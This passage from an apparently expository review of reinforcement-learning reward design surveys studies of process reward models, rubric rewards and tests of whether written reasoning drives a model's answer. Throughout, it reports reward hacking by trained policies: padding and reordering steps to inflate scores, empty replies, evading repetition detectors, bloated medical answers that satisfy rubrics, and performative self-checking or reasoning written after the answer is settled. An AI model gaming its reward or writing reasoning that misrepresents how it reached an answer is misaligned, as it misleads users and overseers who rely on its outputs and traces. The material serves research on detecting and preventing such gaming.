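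With the strict rule, a 7B model's average on programming benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% when training rewarded only format and test results. The process reward grew slowly and stayed moderate. On LiveCodeBench, the policy wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without a process reward, so the extra accuracy didn't come from longer reasoning. The same scorer also raised the average in mathematics from 48.0% to 51.5%.

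These gains are surprising because the scorer was weak. On 219 pairs of reasoning traces that the researchers had checked by hand, it picked the better trace 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A noisy scorer may do less harm if it can only choose between solutions that already work.

But under the strict rule, some updates depend entirely on the scorer. When every program in a GRPO group passes its tests, only the process scores can differ, and GRPO magnifies even differences of 0.01, as it did with format bonuses. Fan and colleagues see this as a benefit because the policy can still learn from such a group, but it helps only if the scorer is right about such small differences. As the policy improves and more groups are entirely correct, the scorer's quirks will have more influence.

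The opposite problem arises when every program fails, because the process reward then has no effect. Verma's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes both sides of this trade-off for agents that use websites. An agent that earned a reward for each step kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Making those rewards depend on completing the task stopped this, but an agent early in training that never completes a task then gets no guidance. The handbook's compromise is to reward structure, safety and verified progress even on failed attempts, but efficiency only on successful ones.

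The strict rule also doesn't require the program to follow from the reasoning, so a policy can earn the full reward with a correct program and a well-rated explanation that played no part in producing the program. The accuracy gains suggest that some of the reasoning was useful, but they can't show how much.

### Fading the step reward, or only subtracting

Another option is to use step scores early in training and then drop them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Each attempt took dozens of turns, in which the model inspected footage or called editing tools. A judge model scored every turn, and a different judge or a program scored the finished edit.

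Training on the finished edit alone raised the average score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding the turn scores at a fixed weight lowered it to 0.334. The model made about three times as many tool calls, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of budget before finishing, compared with 0.3% when only the finished edit counted. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. The judge could score each extra inspection as good practice, but too many inspections left no budget to finish the edit.

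When the researchers instead faded the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average rose to 0.447 and only 6.2% of attempts ran out of budget. Most of the benefit came from the longest task, where the score was 0.293 with fading and 0.201 with the outcome reward alone. On the three shorter tasks, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.568 and 0.559. This fits the usual argument for step rewards, that a single final score is least informative when an attempt mixes many good and bad decisions. But the researchers chose the schedule by watching when the process and outcome scores diverged, which requires a trustworthy outcome score.

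The faded version also used self-correction phrases in 36.0% of its turns, versus 19.0% for the outcome-only version. The researchers didn't check whether the corrections were valid, so these percentages measure the form of the reasoning, not its quality.

Developers can also limit step rules to penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) includes rules that subtract reward when an agent running shell commands repeats a command three times in a row, runs commands that do nothing, or takes a step with no action before the end. The agent can't earn reward from these rules by adding steps. Penalties alone would favour doing very little, so the agent still needs a reward for completing its task. Where a full reference solution exists, a program can also match steps against it exactly, without a learned scorer.

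### Testing a scorer before training on it

All of these methods restrain a scorer whose weaknesses the developer may not know. Stress tests are meant to find those weaknesses first. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems without changing their answers, then counted how often a PRM's score rose by more than a tenth. With Qwen's PRM, adding redundant restatements and checks raised 47.6% of scores by that much. With Math-Shepherd, a PRM that learned from sampled continuations, reordering steps that didn't depend on each other was more effective than adding redundancy, and inflated 32.8% of scores. Reordering also reduced the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correct answers from 0.38 to 0.23. Inserting words such as "clearly" had less effect on both PRMs.

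Tiwari and colleagues found that making solutions wordier barely changed the scores from Qwen's PRM, but they changed the wording within steps and took the minimum step score. Shihab and colleagues added whole steps and analysed the effect on an average of the step scores, so the two results may not conflict. A scorer can pass or fail a test depending on how the developer combines its step scores, and the test is only informative if it combines them the same way as the training run.

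Shihab and Afrin compared the mean and the minimum on Qwen's PRM. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answers to wrong ones, and searched for accompanying edits that would raise the score. Under the mean, 44 edits succeeded, compared with one under the minimum. In a control experiment, versions with meaningless padding again raised the mean, while corrupted arithmetic without padding never did. The minimum was less secure on harder problems, where 19 edits raised it and 41 raised the mean. However, the largest increase in the minimum was only 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the mean. These counts include tiny increases, and only 3.7% of the grade-school problems had an edit that raised the mean by more than 0.1.

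The same researchers then tried to repair the scorer by training it on successful attacks. On problems not used in the repair, the share with at least one successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run. The scorer also got better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. But the worst remaining attack kept more than half of its original effect. All the attacks used for the repair relied on padding, so it is unclear whether the repair would help against other kinds.

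Simple detectors did no better. Shihab and colleagues scored solutions with both the PRM and a general-purpose language model, took the lower score, and flagged solutions for which it rose after an edit. This was the most balanced of their three defences, but it still missed many of the edited solutions. A length penalty helped against added steps but not against reordering.

Both sets of tests mostly use edited versions of complete solutions, so they are unlikely to catch the empty replies that policies learned to produce in Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run and Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only runs. Scoring a few such replies on their own would be easy to add. But Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to evade the blank-line rule and the repetition detector without being shown how, and a fixed list of edits will always leave something out. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run of reinforcement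 learning, with accuracy measured separately from the reward, before anyone relies on a PRM.

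## How are rubric rewards gamed?

A rubric is a weighted checklist that a judge model applies. Developers can read its standards directly, whereas a process reward model's standards are stored in its weights, so developers have to run tests to find out what it overrates. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give this readability as one of the main reasons to use rubrics, along with finer control over what training rewards. Rubric rewards are most common for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. But policies learn to game them too, partly because of how the judge's verdicts are combined into a single number.

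### What a weighted sum rewards

Let s_k be 1 if the judge finds that a text meets criterion k and 0 if not, and let w_k be that criterion's weight. The usual reward is

R = (w_1·s_1 + … + w_K·s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric's critical criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, has a weight of 4. Six easy criteria, such as listing common causes, have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets all six easy criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 6/10. An answer that says to call an ambulance and meets two of the easy criteria also scores 6/10, so training treats the two answers as equally good.

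The sum can also make the easy criteria a better target. If the policy meets each of them half the time, learning to meet them every time adds 0.3 to its average reward. To gain as much from the critical criterion, the policy would have to meet it 95% of the time instead of 20%.

Most of the studies below grade the response the user sees, not the trace. The scoring arithmetic also applies to traces, as do the mistakes a judge makes when comparing text with a checklist. The measured harms apply less well. Bloat matters less in a trace because the user may never read it. The user receives the advice in a response directly, whereas a trace matters mainly through its effect on the answer, and a policy might satisfy a trace rubric without changing its answer.

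### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy earns credit it doesn't deserve. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, provided the rewards for one run, and a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, provided them for another.

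A panel of more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses for evaluation only. On the untrained policy's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as

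(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 50 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 20, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, so the researchers call their figures lower bounds.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge showed the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

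These rates don't separate exploitation from noise very well. An inconsistent judge will reverse some verdicts even if the policy hasn't changed, and some of those reversals count as new credit. When real improvement slows, these reversals make up a larger share of all new credit, so the rate could rise without any new exploitation.

The scores are better evidence. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

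The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds of mistake. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A rubric for reasoning traces seems open to all three. For example, a judge might well give credit for checking the units when the trace only says "I'll check the units."

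When the judge is weak, developers also can't tell from the training reward when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compare the policy's probabilities for those responses with and without the rubric. A small gap means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

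### Good scores on an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad response if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

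On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. The researchers argue that this happens because a rubric's author can easily list what an answer should contain but can't list every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

To check this, they had a model classify 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. What they call absence-based items, which forbid something or require the judge to verify that a claim is true, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based items that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

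This is consistent with the same policy's rising HealthBench score. Presence items also carry 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so the benchmark rewards much the same thing.

Using the strong judge instead of the weak one still reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model when the judges had no rubric.

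The researchers acknowledge three limits. Their reference judges are also models and may share the training judges' blind spots. They trained only once in each configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Their evidence for the cause is correlational. Presence scores, response length and false claims rose together, but the researchers did not change the balance of a rubric and retrain the policy to see whether the problem went away.

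### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) directly tests one possible cause by keeping the same criteria and changing how their scores are combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

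Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts a rubric into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. In the chest-pain example, suppose the ambulance criterion shares a group with two easy ones and the other four easy criteria form a second group. The answer that never mentions an ambulance drops from 0.6 to 0.4, while one that meets exactly the first group still scores 0.6. The bad answer can still earn some reward because the group scores are added together.

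The table gives averages over three training runs for each method.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
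| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and different weights made little difference, but every method that stopped scoring criteria one by one recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Strict grouping doesn't seem essential, since a single overall score did just as well. Putting all the criteria into one group also matched ProRubric on appropriateness, but about two thirds of GRPO's groups of sampled answers then had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

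The paper presents this as a different explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues', but the two are compatible. The way the criteria are added up explains part of the damage, and missing criteria could explain some of the rest. ProRubric's policy still wrote about three times as much as the untrained model, and its responses were much less appropriate. The simpler method of imitating example responses from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. However, it lowered the score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

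The damage also depends on the subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not establish. In science, regrouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5.

A developer can test for this weakness before training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and had the judge score them again. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

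### Gates, dropout and repairs

A stricter way to protect the critical criterion is to give no reward to a response that fails it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. A response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under this rule, the chest-pain answer that omits the ambulance would score 0 instead of 0.6.

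The RLR³ method also uses a program to check criteria wherever it can. For a criterion about a time or a position in the image, for example, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model isn't given the target or the image, so it can't easily supply an answer that the response lacks. On test responses that never gave a final answer, this approach gave undeserved credit 11.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% when a model made the comparison. On responses designed to fool the judge, the rates were 18.0% and 21.2%.

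With each of three training sets, RLR³ had higher average accuracy on 15 benchmarks than RLVR trained on the same data. The averages rose from 76.4% to 77.7%, from 76.4% to 78.1%, and from 77.4% to 78.2%. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't show how much of them came from the gate. But RLVR rewards correct answers, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than another rubric method.

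In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the scoring rule but removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the responses in a GRPO group on the same reduced rubric, so the scores stayed comparable. They hoped that a policy would not learn to rely on a trick for satisfying one criterion if that criterion was often missing.

They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track progress on benchmarks outside the training data. On ResearchQA, a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score for an 8B policy fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and by 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Dropout raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 by 7.0 points on ResearchQA and by 2.0 points in medicine. For the smallest model, 50% dropout made no difference in medicine.

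Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. The ordinary ResearchQA run peaked at 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that the dropout run averaged late in training, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain more from that than from dropout. Dropout also doesn't prevent an answer from making up for one failed criterion by meeting others. When the ambulance criterion is dropped, the answer that omits the ambulance and meets all six easy criteria scores a perfect 1.0.

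In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix rubrics before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch the defect. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric misses the error because it checks only the name.

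The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method. Training with the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

But an attack succeeds only if the response gets full marks, so the procedure finds missing or vague criteria, not responses that make up for one failure with other points. It also weights every criterion equally, so if the chest-pain rubric had seven criteria, an answer that left out only the ambulance would score 0.86.

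### Rubrics for the reasoning itself

In mathematics, a rubric can grade the trace while a program checks the answer. The rubric can catch many errors that the program misses, because right answers often come with bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found this even in grade-school mathematics, and more often on harder problems, though nothing in the setup pushed the model to disguise its reasoning.

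*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen et al., 2025) studies one version of the problem, in which a model jumps suddenly to a correct result with no valid derivation before it. The researchers asked a 4B model for only its final answer, without reasoning, and looked at its 64 most likely replies. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had written miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where its solutions reached the right answer but had other flaws. This suggests that the model often had access to the answer without its written derivation, perhaps from memory, though the researchers note that the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

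They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem and trained a small reward model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against it. This score replaced the usual reward for a correct answer. When tested on solutions with correct answers, the reward model was better than a process reward model at spotting flawed reasoning. However, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

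The table compares the policy trained with these rubrics to one trained on correct answers alone. The first row gives the share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The other rows count flaws in solutions that reached the right answer.

| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a verified solution | 26.7% | 62.6% |
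| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Transformations with unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that didn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Judged by the final answer alone, the share of problems solved at least once also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the improvement isn't just neater presentation. Mang and colleagues attribute the extra harmless errors in the last row to longer and more detailed derivations.

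The study's weak point is its reliance on Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and verified the final solutions. A manual check found that Gemini didn't favour the rubric-trained policy. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, one mistaken approval is enough to count the problem as solved. The researchers also couldn't afford to test Gemini as a scorer without rubrics, so some of the benefit may come from having a strong teacher rather than from the rubrics.

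Scoring a whole solution gives its good and bad steps equal credit, which is also a drawback of outcome rewards. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged the steps in 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. In their method, the judge ties each rubric item to one numbered step, and only that step's tokens receive the credit or penalty.

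In the same setting, an ordinary whole-response rubric reward taught the model to perform self-checking for show. On AIME 2025, self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 per response in the untrained model to 25.4. The step-based method reduced this to 14.8, still about 16 times the original rate. It also cut the share of responses that went round in circles from 48.1% to 26.5%. The researchers attribute the circling to gaming the rubric, but by their own measure it was more common in the untrained model, at 56.8% of responses, mostly without self-correction phrases.

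Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 67.3% with a reward for correct answers, 69.0% with the whole-response rubric added and 72.5% with the step-based one. The share of responses with a right answer and no wrong steps was 34.5% (10 of 29 usable responses) with the whole-response rubric and 46.7% (14 of 30) with the step-based one. Xie and colleagues call this share the "faithful reasoning rate", but it comes from only 30 problems and measures whether the steps are correct, not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

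The method normalises the rubric credit separately from the reward for correct answers, and the researchers say this prevents any response from inflating its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. That claim seems too strong, because the rubric credit is still added to the advantage of every token in the step. Merging the two rewards before normalising lowered average accuracy by only half a point. The normalisation also compares steps by position, so the third step of one solution is compared with the third step of another, even though the two may serve quite different purposes.

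In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the policy write its own criteria for the trace, such as avoiding tangents. A criterion counts only if some traces meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer is above 0.2. This threshold is low. If three of four correct attempts and two of four incorrect ones meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.26 and the criterion passes.

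Adding these rubrics to the reward for correct answers slightly improved an 8B model's accuracy on most benchmarks, for example from 34.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 and from 46.6% to 48.8% on graduate-level science questions. The 4B model improved less. Training on the rubrics alone also improved accuracy, but replacing them with random scores did not. The rubric-only version still used the answer key, because the correlation test requires knowing which attempts were right.

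The researchers also rewarded the policy for writing criteria that passed the test. When they removed this reward, the rubric scores rose steadily but the criteria became no better at predicting correct answers, which suggests the policy was learning to satisfy easy criteria. With the reward, the criteria became more predictive and high scores became harder to get.

Still, a criterion can predict right answers without helping to produce them. A model that already knows the answer has little reason to go off on tangents, so "avoids tangents" could pass the test even if the traces had no effect on the answer. Sheng and colleagues did not alter the traces to see whether the answers changed.

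## How can one tell whether the answer depends on the written reasoning?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a trace can correlate strongly with the answer even when the model answers directly from the prompt. Researchers therefore test whether the answer changes when they cut the trace short, reorder it, replace a step, or black out the evidence it cites. They also look inside the model for an answer it hasn't written yet.

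### Forcing an early answer

The most common test is truncation. The tester cuts a finished trace short, adds the marker that ends the reasoning section and the opening words of an answer, and records how the model completes the answer. Repeating this after every sentence of the trace shows what the model would have answered at each point.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model's answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The 32% is an average across tasks that differed widely, since the forced answer almost never changed when the task was to pick a tool but changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions.

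Forced answers are noisy, which makes it hard to say when the model settled on one. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed and quickly changed back about three times per trace. *Drop the Act* (2026) counts every step after the first correct forced answer as performative. But a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so this rule can start counting from a lucky guess that the model abandons a sentence later. Datta and colleagues count from the last change instead, and their smoothed version ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several steps, which seems safer.

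### Causal importance

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn truncation into a score called causal importance. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when forced to answer after the first k tokens of its trace, and let p_T be the same probability after all T tokens. The score is

causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

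JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes: the model gives that answer or it doesn't. If h(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of such a distribution in bits, then

JS(p, q) = h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2

The divergence is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, and 1 if one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

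Suppose a model answers a history question and a logic puzzle, each with four options, and writes five steps of equal length for each. It is nearly certain of the history answer from the start, but it is guessing on the logic puzzle until the fourth step. To keep the sum short, the table uses answers forced after each step instead of after each token.

| Steps kept | History: probability of final answer | Divergence | Puzzle: probability of final answer | Divergence |
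|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.422 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.003** | | **0.281** |

The history trace has almost no causal importance, because the model would have given the same answer after one step. Calculating causal importance doesn't require an answer key, because it uses the model's own final answer.

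Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because they depend on the number of possible answers and the length of the trace. If a model starts at chance and becomes certain only at the very end of a long trace, the score approaches 0.31 on a yes/no question, 0.55 on a four-option question, and nearly 1 when the answer is a long number. If the model adds ten steps of checking after solving the puzzle, the score falls from 0.28 to 0.09, even though the model needed the original steps just as much.

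A low score isn't necessarily a fault, either. A model that can multiply 17 by 6 without writing anything down doesn't need a trace, so a low score there is due more to the easy question than to the training.

### Problems with cutting

Cutting the trace short leaves the prompt in place, and the prompt may contain a shortcut, such as an answer key in an AI tutor's instructions. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) warns that an early correct answer may then come from the key rather than the trace. Such an answer is still good evidence that the model doesn't need its trace, but it doesn't show that the first few steps contained the solution.

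A trace that stops mid-argument is also an unusual input, which may confuse the model. If it does, the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the missing steps, and the test will overstate their causal importance. Boppana and colleagues found signs of such confusion in smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers predicted the final answer less well in the second half of the trace than in the first.

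Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, raise the different objection that cutting removes information as well as reasoning, so a high score may only show that the model is sensitive to lost content. Their test keeps every line of the trace but shuffles the order. The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after the original trace, minus the same quantity averaged over several shuffled versions.

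Shuffling seems too narrow to replace truncation. If the model works out three separate facts in a trace and needs all of them, their order may not matter, and the score could be close to zero even though the answer depends on every line. Shuffling also keeps any line that states the answer in the trace. And because *CRoS* was designed as a training reward, it calculates these probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The score therefore measures how the old model would use the text, which may differ from how the trained model uses it.

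### Can another reader recover the answer?

A trace can affect the model's answer and still be useless to a reader, for example if it uses a private code. Yu and colleagues therefore pair causal importance with sufficiency, which tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to a second model, the verifier, once with the question and once without. They tell the verifier to follow the trace exactly, add no outside knowledge, and report if it can't find an answer. Sufficiency is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

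The error-free trace for 17 × 6 from earlier ends with "60 + 42 is 102." With the 102 deleted, a verifier can still add 60 and 42 without seeing the question, so sufficiency is 1. But if the model had reached 102 before writing anything, causal importance is close to 0. If the trace instead said only "I'll multiply the two numbers carefully," the verifier couldn't find the answer without the question. Sufficiency would then be 0 if the verifier could find the answer with the question.

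The researchers call this a permissive measure, because a trace can skip important steps and still point to one answer. A model could also pass by copying the question into its trace, so they made a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question too. The formula as written also counts it as agreement when the verifier finds no answer either time, so anyone using the measure should count that case as a failure. The choice of verifier seems to matter little. Scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation above 0.95, though both models come from OpenAI and may behave similarly.

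### Reading the answer inside the model

Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a small classifier that weighs the activations from all the tokens so far and predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose. At the same points in each trace, they forced the model to answer and also asked a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which option the text so far pointed to. They call a trace performative to the extent that the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice better than the monitor does.

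The experiments used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of general-knowledge questions, the best probe for R1 predicted the final choice with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. The probe and the forced answers had accuracy well above chance from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with lower accuracy and improved more gradually.

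The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The resulting rate is near 0 when the text reveals the answer about as fast as the answer becomes readable inside the model.

| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
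| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the benchmarks is large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The rate also measures how quickly the monitor catches up, not how far behind it starts. If a trace concealed an early decision throughout, the probe's accuracy would stay high and the monitor's would stay low, so the rate would be 0. The gap also depends partly on the monitor's instructions, which were to give no answer when in doubt. But the instructions were the same for both benchmarks, so they can't easily explain the contrast.

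One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual choice a probability above 90% before the trace began. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at around the step where R1 noticed that the question was about Python 3. The researchers stress in their summary of the work that "performative" doesn't mean deceptive. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text has to be useful to the model but doesn't have to reflect how confident the model is.

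A probe may find an answer before the model has settled on it, by combining hints that the model hasn't yet combined. The researchers tried to rule this out with a probe trained on random labels, which did no better than chance. That result is weak evidence, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions. The forced answers are more convincing, since the model produces them itself and they show the same pattern.

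### Is the rest of the text just checking?

A model, like a person, might still check an answer it is 95% sure of. Boppana and colleagues tested how much the later text affected accuracy by stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. So most of the later text on the easy MMLU-Redux questions made no difference, but the small loss of accuracy there suggests that some of it corrected mistakes.

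Changes of direction, marked by phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", also seem to be a sign of real uncertainty about the question. If they were all performative, they should be as common in confident traces as in uncertain ones. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Changes of direction occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in those traces and 0.045 in the others, and the pattern was similar for GPT-OSS. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows a large shift is too strong.

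Phrases of reconsideration are a poor guide to when the model's internal answer changes. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to use them in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the shift. These results also depended on the window size. The phrases' link with uncertainty might disappear if training rewarded them, as the rubric in Xie and colleagues' experiment appeared to do.

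### Looking at individual steps

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the reasoning steps a model writes after it has committed to an answer. They studied nine open models on seven benchmarks using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to get token probabilities. At the end of each step, they counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and they checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

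The other 38.1% weren't necessarily performative. The lens detects readiness to write a particular token, which sometimes comes after the text has already worked out the answer. In one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 only when the model wrote, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

A trace can also be necessary even when it matches badly. On ProsQA, a planning task, models almost never found the answer without a trace but were right more than 94% of the time with one. Yet its match rates were among the lowest in the study, down to 4.4% of steps for one model. Li and colleagues see a trade-off between usefulness and honest timing, and across all the benchmarks, traces did help more where the match was worse. But that relationship disappears when ProsQA is left out. A simpler reading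 is that a trace's timing and the answer's dependence on it are separate properties.

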